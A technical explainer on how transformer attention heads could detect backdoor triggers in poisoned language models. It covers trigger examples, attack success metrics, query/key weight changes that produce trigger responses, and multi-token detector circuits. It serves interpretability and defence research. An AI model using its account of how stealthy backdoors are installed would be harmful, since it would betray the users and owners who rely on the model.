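# How transformer attention layers recognise backdoor triggers

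## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does an attention layer compute?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Someone who controls part of the training data can install a backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor during everyday use.

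In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of French-English models that they trained from scratch, with backdoors planted on purpose as test material for other researchers. One harmless backdoor is triggered by a sequence of three Latin words. When the sequence appears in English text, the model continues in French instead of English. The team planted this backdoor with 25,600 samples, each made by inserting the Latin words into a natural English passage and following it with French. Each sample appeared once in a training run of trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the trigger switched the 8-billion-parameter model to French 98.9% of the time. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) chose this model for close study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* because its payload is benign and easy to measure. *Language Triggers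 Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also analyses language-switching triggers.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines triggers broadly enough to include more than fixed strings. Let $x$ be a prompt, $t$ a trigger, and $g(x,t)$ the prompt with the trigger applied. A backdoored model responds normally to $x$ and gives the attacker's chosen response to $g(x,t)$. Applying the trigger can mean inserting a word, or rewriting the prompt in a certain style or with a certain sentence structure. The triggers in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately poisoned models, include both the token "pls" and phrasing in Gen-Z slang. An attention head can respond to the one fixed vector for "pls", whereas a style is spread over many possible words.

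Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well a backdoor works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as the capital of Peru, and poisoned them so that the prefix "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which this behaviour, the payload, appears, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, since a large drop would make the attack easier to notice. *ToxScreen* adds that a stealthy backdoor is also specific, meaning that only the intended trigger, and not similar text, should set off the payload.

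"Trigger detection" has two meanings in this literature. It often means a defender's attempt to find an unknown trigger in a suspect model, or at least to establish that one exists. It can also mean the model's own recognition of the trigger, which is the subject here. Some internal quantity must differ between triggered and untriggered inputs, because otherwise the payload could not be conditional.

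Weights can reveal a trigger even if the backdoor doesn't need them, as one of Khilar's results shows. The method compares a suspect model's early-layer weights with those of a trusted reference and ranks every token by how much fine-tuning changed the way the model processes it. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it ranks "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, so it finds part of the trigger. But when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, attack success was still 0.97.

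### One sentence through a transformer

A tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "The ferry leaves at noon" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. In Khilar's model, for example, "Quartz ledger:" becomes the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". For simplicity, assume the ferry sentence has five tokens, one per word. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, this vector has 4,096 entries.

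The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position. Every later layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of most of the notation below, calls these steps "reading" and "writing". Both words refer to multiplication by a matrix.

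A standard transformer layer consists of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

Consider what one head does at the position of "noon". Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. The head computes a query for the position doing the attending and a key for each position it could attend to:

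$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j$$

Queries and keys are much shorter than residual vectors, often 64 or 128 entries long. A head therefore responds to only a small part of what the residual stream contains. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$ to keep its size under control:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

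The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK matrix. It determines the score between any two residual vectors. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either vector when the other is fixed.

In models that generate text, a causal mask then prevents position $i$ from attending to any later position, so "The" can attend only to itself, while "noon" can attend to all five tokens. As Kulumba and colleagues point out, only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model computes its next-token prediction there. A trigger earlier in the prompt can change the next token only by affecting that position.

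Softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose that at "noon" the head gives "ferry" a score of 3 and each of the other four tokens a score of 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, "ferry" receives $20.1/24.1$, or 0.83 of the attention, and each other token gets about 0.04. Each weight depends on all five scores, so "ferry" could gain weight because its own score rose or because the others fell, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

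So far the head has settled only where to take information from. What it takes depends on the other two matrices. The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds that to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

In the example, most of what the head writes at "noon" comes from "ferry". Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this computation are separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from them. A head can therefore have a distinctive attention pattern and still write almost nothing that affects the model's output.

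The MLP then applies a non-linear function to the updated vector at each position and adds the result to that vector. It has no direct access to other positions, but it can combine information that attention has already gathered at the same position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "noon" into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine the probabilities for the next token.

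### Why the first attention layer is a special case

In most of the network, $x_i$ is the token's original embedding plus whatever earlier heads and MLPs have added, so the key at "leaves" may reflect that a ferry is leaving. In the first attention layer, layer 0, the vector at "leaves" is just the token's embedding, which is the same as in a sentence about autumn trees.

Elhage and colleagues put this in matrix form. If the columns of $W_E$ are the token embeddings, then for a first-layer head

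$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$$

is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the score, up to the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$, when one token is at the attending position and another is at the attended one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to inspect by eye. In principle, though, a researcher can compute any of them without running the model on a single prompt. No such table exists for later layers, because the vectors there depend on the rest of the input.

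The formula leaves out some details of real models. One is position. Some models add a position vector to each embedding before the first layer. Others use rotary embeddings, which turn the query and key by an angle that depends on where they are, so that the score varies with the distance between tokens. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note, rotary models therefore have scores that reflect positional information absent from the residual stream. Another is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the head uses it. Elhage and colleagues set it aside to keep the algebra clean. It works on one position at a time, so it brings in nothing about the neighbouring words. With both details restored, a first-layer score still depends on just two tokens and their positions. (The attention weight depends on more,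 because every visible token contributes to the softmax denominator.)

A single first-layer score can therefore be high for one token, or for a pair such as "ledger" attending to "artz" one place earlier, but it cannot be high only for a specific sequence of four tokens, or of nine, as in Gaperon's Latin phrase. Recognising a longer trigger takes several scores or several heads, and a later computation that combines their outputs.

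### What would count as a detector circuit

In research on the internals of neural networks, a "circuit" is a minimal set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any trigger-conditioned behaviour requires the network to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers and redirect the output. This suggests a working definition, in which a group of components is a detector circuit for a trigger if it meets three conditions.

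1. **Selective response.** The components behave differently on the trigger than on near-miss controls, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not set off the payload. Kulumba and colleagues use the nine Latin tokens in scrambled order. Plain English would be too easy a comparison, because a head that responded to any Latin at all would pass.
2. **A signal that later components read.** The group writes something to the residual stream, and later heads or MLPs compute something different as a result. Researchers test this with activation patching: they copy an internal activation from a triggered run into an untriggered one and measure whether the output moves towards the payload.
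3. **Necessity for the payload.** When researchers remove or neutralise the group, an operation known as ablation, the payload weakens or disappears. The rest of the model should keep working, since almost any behaviour will vanish if the damage is broad enough.

If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is necessary. Kamath and colleagues found something similar when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a repeated name. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads to change the prediction, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. The necessity condition therefore applies to the group of heads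 as a whole, and a null result from removing one head is weak evidence that the group is unnecessary.

High attention on a trigger does not by itself meet any of the three conditions. The head might not be selective, attending just as strongly to any rare word. Its value and output matrices might write next to nothing, or write something that no later component uses. The payload might also depend on a different route through the network. Nor does seeing where a head attends explain why it attends there. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Their earlier analysis traced the completion "Sally" to attention on the first "Sally", but did not explain why the head attended to that token rather than another. To explain that, they had to break the attention score into contributions from the query side and the key side.

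*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) tests whether certain attention heads contribute to the backdoor in sentiment classifiers. The classifiers were backdoored versions of BERT, an older kind of transformer without a causal mask. In many of them, some heads shifted their attention to the trigger word whenever it appeared. When Lyu disabled these heads, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by about 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, which shows that the heads contributed to the backdoor. But attacks of this type usually succeed more than 95% of the time, so most of the triggered reviews were probably still misclassified with those heads disabled.

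## How can a first-layer attention head single out one token?

A first-layer head receives only token embeddings and positions, so it can single out one token in only a few ways. Writing out the full attention score shows what they are.

### The terms of the attention score

The basic score is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j/\sqrt{d_h}$. Suppose the model adds a position vector $p_i$ to each token embedding $e_i$, so that the first layer receives $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Many implementations also add a constant vector, known as a bias, to every query and every key:

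$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$$

Multiplying query by key then gives seven terms:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The split into content and position follows O'Desky (2026), *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, and the treatment of the biases follows Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), *Multi-Head Attention*. The term $e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$ depends only on the two tokens. The two mixed terms can make a token attend more to certain positions, or a position attend more to certain tokens. The term $p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j$ lets a head attend to the previous position, for example, whatever the tokens are.

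The last two terms, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$ and $b_Q^\top b_K$, contain nothing about the attended position $j$. Call their combined contribution to the score $c_i$. Softmax removes it:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c_i}} = \frac{e^{c_i}\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c_i}\sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Raising all of a querying token's attention scores by the same amount does not change its attention weights, so the token can only affect those weights by raising some scores more than others.

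Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the effect of key and query biases in RoBERTa and BART, two older language models. They replaced every key bias with random numbers between −5 and 5 and ran 100 sentences through each model. The final hidden states changed by less than 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding. On a sentiment task, a RoBERTa model's accuracy stayed at 96% with random key biases but fell to 70% with random query biases. So in models of this type, an attacker could not plant a trigger response by training only the key biases, or by any other change that only adds the same vector to every key.

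The query bias matters because the term $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ does depend on the attended token. It doesn't depend on the querying token, so it gives the head a preference for certain tokens whatever the query is. Write $r_{ij}$ for the rest of the score. The attention weight becomes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{g_j\, e^{r_{ij}}}{\sum_m g_m\, e^{r_{im}}}, \qquad g_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_Q^\top W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

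Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, derive the same multiplicative form in image models, where they add to each token a learned score that is the same for every query. They call $g_j$ a gate. If a trigger's shared score is 5, its gate is $e^5$, or about 148, so it draws as much attention as 148 otherwise identical tokens with a shared score of 0. Kamath and colleagues report signs of such preferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the query bias raises the score of any name in some heads, and the score of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in others.

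Many models, such as Google's T5 and PaLM, have no bias terms (Su Jianlin, 2023, *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*). A head in such a model can still have a fixed preference, because the embeddings may share a common component. If $x_i = \mu + \tilde{x}_i$, where $\mu$ is the average embedding, then $\mu^\top W_{QK} x_j$ is the same for every query and acts as a query bias. In their image models, Herr and colleagues found that the learned score came to approximate the average score a token receives from all queries. The match grew closer with depth, so first-layer heads may depend less on shared preferences than later heads do.

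### What rotary encoding changes

Most current language models use rotary encoding instead of added position vectors. In O'Desky's form, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{k_j^\top R^{\,i-j} q_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $i-j$ is the distance between the tokens. All the positional information is now inside the product of query and key.

In a rotary model, the key bias no longer cancels. With $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$, the bias adds $b_K^\top R^{\,i-j} q_i$ to the attention score, and this term depends on the distance $i-j$. A key bias can therefore make a token attend to certain distances. It still can't favour one attended token over another at the same distance, because the term doesn't depend on $x_j$. The query bias can still favour particular tokens, but the strength of that preference changes with distance.

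How much the attention score changes with distance depends on which entries of the query and key carry the signal. Rotary encoding groups the entries into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. In a head with 64 pairs and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. If the query and key line up in that pair at distance zero, its contribution to the score is almost exactly reversed at a distance of three tokens. Pair 55 turns by only 0.00037 radians per token, so over 1,000 tokens it turns 21 degrees and keeps 93% of its contribution.

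A head that has to detect a trigger anywhere in a prompt therefore does better with slow pairs, while one that has to detect a word exactly one place back needs fast pairs. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) likewise reports that low frequencies support attention to content and high frequencies support attention to position. A head can also combine the two. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes one that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the immediately preceding token. The same paper proves that content matching through rotated entries cannot stay reliable at every length. Pair 55, for example, takes about 4,300 tokens to make a quarter turn, and beyond that distance its contribution becomes negative. Some models avoid this problem by rotating only part of each query and key. The unrotated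 entries then match content independently of position, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

### Key-side and query-side responses

Suppose a first-layer head responds to "ledger" in the prompt "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?", which uses the trigger from Khilar's experiments. In the table of scores between all pairs of tokens, the column for "ledger" holds the scores it receives, and its row holds the scores it gives.

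A head has a key-side response to "ledger" if the column contains high values for most querying tokens. Other positions then attend to "ledger" whenever the attention mask allows it. The head has a query-side response if the row is unusual. The position of "ledger" then attends somewhere that an ordinary noun in its place would not, perhaps to "artz" just before it. $W_{QK}$ need not be symmetric, so the row and the column can differ, and a head can have either response without the other.

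With a key-side response, every later position can receive information from the trigger within one attention layer, including the last position, where the model predicts the next token. A query-side response instead brings information to the trigger's own position, so a later layer has to move it to the last position unless the trigger is already there.

The causal mask also affects query-side and key-side responses differently. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, always with a weight of 1, so a trigger there cannot produce a query-side response. If the trigger is the last token, no later position can attend to it, so a key-side response can appear only in the trigger's attention to itself.

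McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* gives a simple way to look at one row. It multiplies a token's embedding by $W_Q^\top W_K$, which gives a vector describing what the token attends to, and lists the vocabulary embeddings closest to that vector. In one first-layer head of BERT, "drive" gives "disk", "disc", "leaf" and "flash", and "dog" gives "hot", "sent", "watch" and "guard". The head seems to attend to words that settle which sense of "drive" or "dog" is meant. For "sofa", though, it gives mostly word fragments. McCormick picked out the clear cases from many unclear ones, and the method leaves out positions and biases, so these lists are best treated as hints about what a head does.

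Changing only the query side or the key side of an attention score can change a model's output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow, certain heads compare the colour with the fruit. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, and the answer flipped from yes to no. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they removed from the key side the information that "Sally" was the name of an aunt or uncle, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Both experiments involve features that don't exist yet in the first layer, but first-layer scores have the same two-sided form.

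### Training only the queries or only the keys

The attention score depends on the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so training either matrix alone can produce either a query-side or a key-side response.

If the keys are held fixed, a change $\Delta W_Q$ to the query matrix $W_Q$ adds $x_i^\top \Delta W_Q^\top W_K x_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ to the score. Let $\Delta W_Q = a\,\hat{t}^\top$, where $\hat{t}$ is the unit vector along the trigger's embedding and $a is some vector. Each token's query then moves by $a$ times the dot product of its embedding with $\hat{t}$. In this query-side response, the trigger's query moves a long way, while the queries of tokens with unrelated embeddings hardly move.

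If $\hat{t}$ is replaced with the direction of $\mu$, the component that all embeddings share, every query moves by roughly the same amount. If $a$ also points along the trigger's existing key, every later position attends more to the trigger, and the head has a key-side response even though no key has changed. This route is not very selective. Tens of thousands of tokens share a key space of 64 or 128 dimensions, so some will have keys close to the trigger's, and their scores rise too.

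With $W_Q$ fixed, a change $\Delta W_K = a\,\hat{t}^\top$ moves the trigger's key and leaves unrelated keys unchanged, which is the more direct way to get a key-side response. It works across the prompt only if most queries already have a component along $a$, because a position whose query is at right angles to $a$ gives the trigger the same score as before. To get a query-side response from key weights, training has to move the key of some other token, such as "artz", towards the trigger's existing query. Any token with a similar query will then attend more to "artz" as well.

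Knowing which matrix an attacker trained therefore doesn't settle whether to look for unusual attention to the trigger or unusual attention from it.

### How long prompts dilute a response

A high score does not guarantee much attention, because the trigger competes with every other visible token. If the trigger has score $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens have score 0, the trigger's weight is

$$A = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

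With a score of 5 and 8 tokens, this is $148.4/155.4$, or about 95%. With 1,000 tokens it is $148.4/1147.4$, or about 13%. Solving for the score gives

$$s = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

so each tenfold increase in length raises the required score by about 2.3.

| Visible tokens | Weight on the trigger at a score of 5 | Score needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 4.89 |
| 100 | 60% | 7.54 |
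| 1,000 | 13% | 9.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 14.46 |

Real scores are not all 0, so the trigger usually needs a higher score to get the same weight. If the other scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average of their exponentials is $e^2$ instead of 1, and the trigger's score must be about 2 points higher. A single high-scoring token can reduce the trigger's weight even more. Among 8 tokens, a trigger with a score of 5 gets 95% of the weight if the others all score 0, but only 27% if one of them scores 6.

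Dilution depends on how many tokens a position can attend to, and the last position can attend to the most. In the "Quartz ledger:" prompt, "What" comes right after the four trigger tokens and can attend to only five tokens, including itself. A score of 5 for "ledger" gives it 97% of the attention there, however long the rest of the prompt is. The first layer could mark the trigger at these nearby positions, and later layers could pass the mark on. A researcher who measured attention only from the last position would miss this response.

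### What the head writes

Attention has no effect on the rest of the network until the head writes something. Suppose that one neutral token in a prompt becomes the trigger, and that its weight rises to $A$. Let $v_t$ be the trigger's value vector and $\bar{v}$ the average value of the other tokens. If attention was evenly spread before, the head's output at the attending position changes by approximately

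$$A\, W_O (v_t - \bar{v})$$

The change is close to zero if $A$ is tiny, if the trigger's value resembles the other tokens' values, or if $W_O$ maps the difference to zero. Even a large change has no effect downstream if it lies in a direction that no later component uses.

Attention sinks are a common example of heavy attention that moves almost no information. A sink is a token, often the first in the prompt, that attracts a large share of attention from nearly every position. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary queries point towards the sink's key in the heads' query-key space, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while the keys of ordinary tokens point away from it. The value matrix maps the sink to a vector close to zero, so a head can attend heavily to the sink and leave the residual stream almost unchanged. *When Attention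 Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports further evidence for this reading. When the researchers gave a model extra learned keys that corresponded to no token, the sink moved from the first token to those keys.

Chen and colleagues report that the extreme activations behind these sinks first appear in early MLPs, and so after the first attention layer. A first-layer head could still respond similarly to a trigger, giving it high attention scores but a value vector near zero. This would look like strong trigger detection on an attention map, but it would have little effect beyond taking attention away from other tokens.

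A trigger may also be detectable when its attention weight is small. If attention is uniform over 1,000 tokens, the trigger gets a weight of only 0.1%, but its value vector may point in a direction that other tokens rarely use, and a later layer could amplify that small signal. Raising the trigger's score by 5 increases its weight to about 13%, which makes the signal about 130 times stronger. In a long prompt, that may be enough, even though 13% looks weak on an attention map.

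The formula is different for a query-side response, because the head writes a new mixture of the values of the tokens that the trigger attends to. If the trigger attends to a fixed token, such as a beginning-of-text marker, it can receive the same vector in every prompt, which later layers could use as a flag. If it attends to whichever noun came before it, the vector changes from prompt to prompt and is harder to use as a signal that the trigger is present.

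A model can recognise a one-token trigger without attention, because the embedding already identifies the token at its own position and the first MLP can respond to it there. Attention moves that information to other positions and combines it with information about neighbouring tokens. Combining matters most when the trigger is a phrase.

### Triggers of more than one token

Suppose the trigger is "copper lantern", in that order, and each word is one token. The near-miss controls are "lantern copper", "copper kettle" and "iron lantern". Each pair comes at the end of an eight-token prompt.

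A single head could have a key-side response to both words, giving each a score of 5 and everything else 0. If both words' values contain the same "trigger" direction, the head writes an amount equal to their combined attention. That amount is $296.8/302.8$, or 0.98, when both words are present and 0.95 when only one is. Attention weights must sum to one, so a second match mostly takes attention from the first instead of adding to it. The head therefore responds almost as strongly to "copper" or "lantern" alone as to both together, but the backdoor requires both.

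Two heads solve this part of the problem. One gives a score of 5 to "copper" and the other gives the same score to "lantern", and each writes to its own direction in the residual stream. The amounts in the two directions add up to 1.91 when both words are present and 0.95 when only one is. A neuron in the following MLP can add the two amounts, subtract a threshold of 1.5 and output the result, or zero if it is negative. The neuron outputs 0.41 for the full phrase and 0 for either word alone. But it also outputs 0.41 for "lantern copper", because neither head uses the order of the words.

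A single head can also get the order of two tokens right by combining the query and key sides. For example, the score could be 5 when "lantern" attends to "copper" and 0 for all other pairs. The causal mask enforces the order because "lantern" cannot attend to a "copper" that comes after it. The table shows the result at the last position for each arrangement; for the pair score, the number is the weight on "copper".

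| Last two words | One head, either word | Two heads and a neuron | One head, pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| copper lantern | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| lantern copper | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| copper kettle | 0.95 | 0 | 0.13 |
| iron lantern | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The pair score separates the trigger from all three controls, with some leakage where attention is uniform and "copper" receives one eighth of it. The score would also respond to "copper" and "lantern" several words apart, unless the head uses fast rotary pairs to require that the words be adjacent.

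Even so, this head writes only the value of "copper", and "lantern" affects only how much of it the head writes. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. If one head uses an earlier "keep" to make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely, it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because it copies the same information from "keep" whether "in" or "at" is attending. A head that serves several triggers could mix up their payloads in the same way.

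Pair scores also fail when the trigger has three tokens, as in "copper lantern nine". At "nine", a head can give a high score to "lantern" one place back and to "copper" two places back, but it combines them under a single softmax, so it responds to either word alone. Two heads and an MLP can detect the full phrase. One head attends one place back and the other two places back, and each copies the word it finds into a separate direction. A neuron then adds 1 if the current token is "nine", 0.95 if "lantern" was one place back, and 0.95 if "copper" was two places back. The total is 2.91 (using unrounded values) for the full phrase and at most 1.95 if any word is wrong or out of place, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases.

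Language models do copy information about neighbouring tokens in this way. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that take "Aunt" from one position and write "the last token was Aunt" at the next. Once this information is in the residual stream, later attention layers can use it in their scores. A second-layer head can give a high score to "lantern" only where "copper" came before it, which no first-layer head could do from a later position in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it's the main reason their two-layer models can express more than their one-layer models.

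A single full layer could in principle recognise Gaperon's nine-token Latin phrase, with eight heads copying the eight preceding tokens into separate directions and one neuron checking them all. A model could also use four layers, if each layer doubles the number of tokens that a position has information about, to two, four, eight and then sixteen. Either way, a long phrase leaves less room for error. In the single-layer case, if each head puts 95% of its attention on the right token, the neuron receives 8.6 for the full phrase and 7.65 with one earlier word wrong. At 50%, the totals are 5.0 and 4.5, and a threshold low enough to catch every real trigger may also let through some phrases that are one word off.

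## What do first-layer heads respond to in models without a backdoor?

First-layer heads respond strongly to particular tokens even in models without a backdoor. One reason is that tokenizers split less common words into pieces. For example, the tokenizer for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". The model has to combine the pieces before it can use the word, a step that researchers call detokenization. A head that attends from "tarian" to "Liber" does much the same thing as a head that recognises a two-token trigger.

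### How GPT-2's first layer pairs up tokens

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied this step in the smallest GPT-2 using only its weights. The model has 12 heads in its first attention layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They expanded each head's attention score into token, position and bias terms, but kept a detail that simpler treatments drop. Layer normalisation divides each vector by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its entries, so the term for a pair of tokens is

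$$T^{ee}_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ also includes the linear part of the normalisation. Position still affects this term slightly, because $\sigma$ is computed from the sum of the token and position vectors.

They chose a current token, computed the term with every token in the vocabulary, and ranked the results. In head 7 (counting from 0), the top-ranked token for "iens" is " sap" and the second is "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "yo" to "Tok" and " Einstein" to " Albert". For " chloride", it ranks " aluminum" first, " copper" third and " sodium" seventh. A "copper chloride" response resembles the "copper lantern" detector described earlier, but GPT-2 learned it from ordinary text.

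A top rank means little by itself, because every token has a highest-scoring partner in every head, which makes about 600,000 top-ranked pairs in this layer. To check whether their examples were typical, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with counts of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the current one in the text scores higher than a token that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over all current tokens, it was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6. It was only 0.40 for head 1, which mostly gives its highest scores to copies of the current token. For example, "iens" attends to an earlier "iens", which doesn't help the model build "sapiens".

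Rare tokens also attract attention whatever the current token is. This preference comes from the query bias, and in head 7 its correlation with token frequency is −0.68. Layer normalisation makes embedding lengths almost equal, so length doesn't explain the preference. Head 7 would therefore give extra attention to a trigger made of rare tokens even before any poisoning. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query bias, so a similar preference in them would have to come from a component their embeddings share.

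The first token in a prompt also gets extra attention because of its position. GPT-2's first position vector has an unusually high variance, so layer normalisation shrinks the attention scores there. Those scores would otherwise be negative, and shrinking them towards zero leaves them higher than many of the scores at other positions. In longer prompts, the preference for nearby tokens can outweigh this effect. But an experimenter who always puts the trigger first could easily mistake a response to its position for a response to the trigger itself.

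### Heads that summarise the recent text

Whether two tokens with a high pair score actually interact depends on how far apart they are and which distances the head prefers. To isolate that preference, imagine a prompt in which every token is the same, so that only position affects the attention weights. Call the resulting weights $\pi_j$, and let $f_j$ be the exponential of the part of the score that depends on content. For a fixed querying token, the real attention weight is then approximately

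$$A_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j f_j}{\sum_m \pi_m f_m}$$

Layer normalisation prevents an exact split, but a refined version of this approximation typically misplaces only about 5% of the attention. GPT-2's first-layer heads fall into groups based on their position weights and token preferences.

| Heads | Where they mostly attend |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | The previous five or so tokens |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Recent text, with a preference that fades over about 50 tokens |
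| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token, or the token itself |
| 11 | No clear description |

Heads 3, 4 and 7 are the most plausible candidates for word joining. Head 6 has a higher AUROC than head 3 (0.63) or head 4 (0.69), but it spreads its attention far too widely to pick out the preceding word piece. Its high AUROC may reflect shared topics, because tokens that form common pairs also tend to appear in the same passages.

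The six broad heads behave more simply than the attention formula suggests, because the denominator $\sum_m \pi_m f_m$ is nearly constant for text of a given kind. It is a weighted average over many tokens, so the effects of unusual tokens tend to cancel out. If the tokens were independent draws, its variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(f)\sum_m \pi_m^2$. For a head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens, $\sum_m \pi_m^2 = 1/n$, so the standard deviation with 50 tokens is about a third of that with five.

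This makes it possible to build a frozen version of the six heads. The first step is to fix " the" as the querying token and run GPT-2 on one ordinary text to measure each head's denominator, $Z_h$. With the denominators held at those values, every vocabulary token $t$ makes a fixed contribution:

$$c(t) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(t)}{Z_h}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, e_t$$

The six heads have similar position preferences, so their combined output is roughly $\sum_j \pi_j\, c(t_j)$. This "bag of words" records which words appeared recently but almost nothing about their order.

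Multiplying $c(t)$ by the input weights of a neuron in the first MLP shows how much each token raises or lowers that neuron's input. Of the 3,072 neurons in this MLP, about 100 have at least one token with a contribution above 5. Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable topic, language or style. Tokens such as " UK", " London", " colour" and " whilst" raise neuron 704's input, while " color", " mom" and " Texas" lower it, so the neuron separates British and other Commonwealth English from American English. Neuron 1710 responds to religious text. The frozen circuit's predictions for this neuron are off by about 0.5 at individual tokens, but they mostly match the real model on when it is active.

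Neurons like these could recognise a style trigger, such as the Gen-Z slang in *ToxScreen*, without any head singling out one token. Poisoning might only need to connect an existing style neuron to the payload. The same neurons probably cause false positives for phrase triggers. If a neuron responds to Latin words in general, Gaperon's nine trigger tokens should activate it in almost any order.

### Word joining beyond the first layer

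High pair scores in the first layer don't establish that a model joins words there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this with activation patching. They artificially split words that are normally one token in Meta's Llama 2 7B, then compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the vector for the intact word. Splitting "poor" into "po" + "or" gave a vector very similar to the original (cosine similarity 0.91), while splitting "error" into "err" + "or" gave a much less similar one (0.48).

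Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the successful split into the failed one moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. Patching the first layer had no effect.

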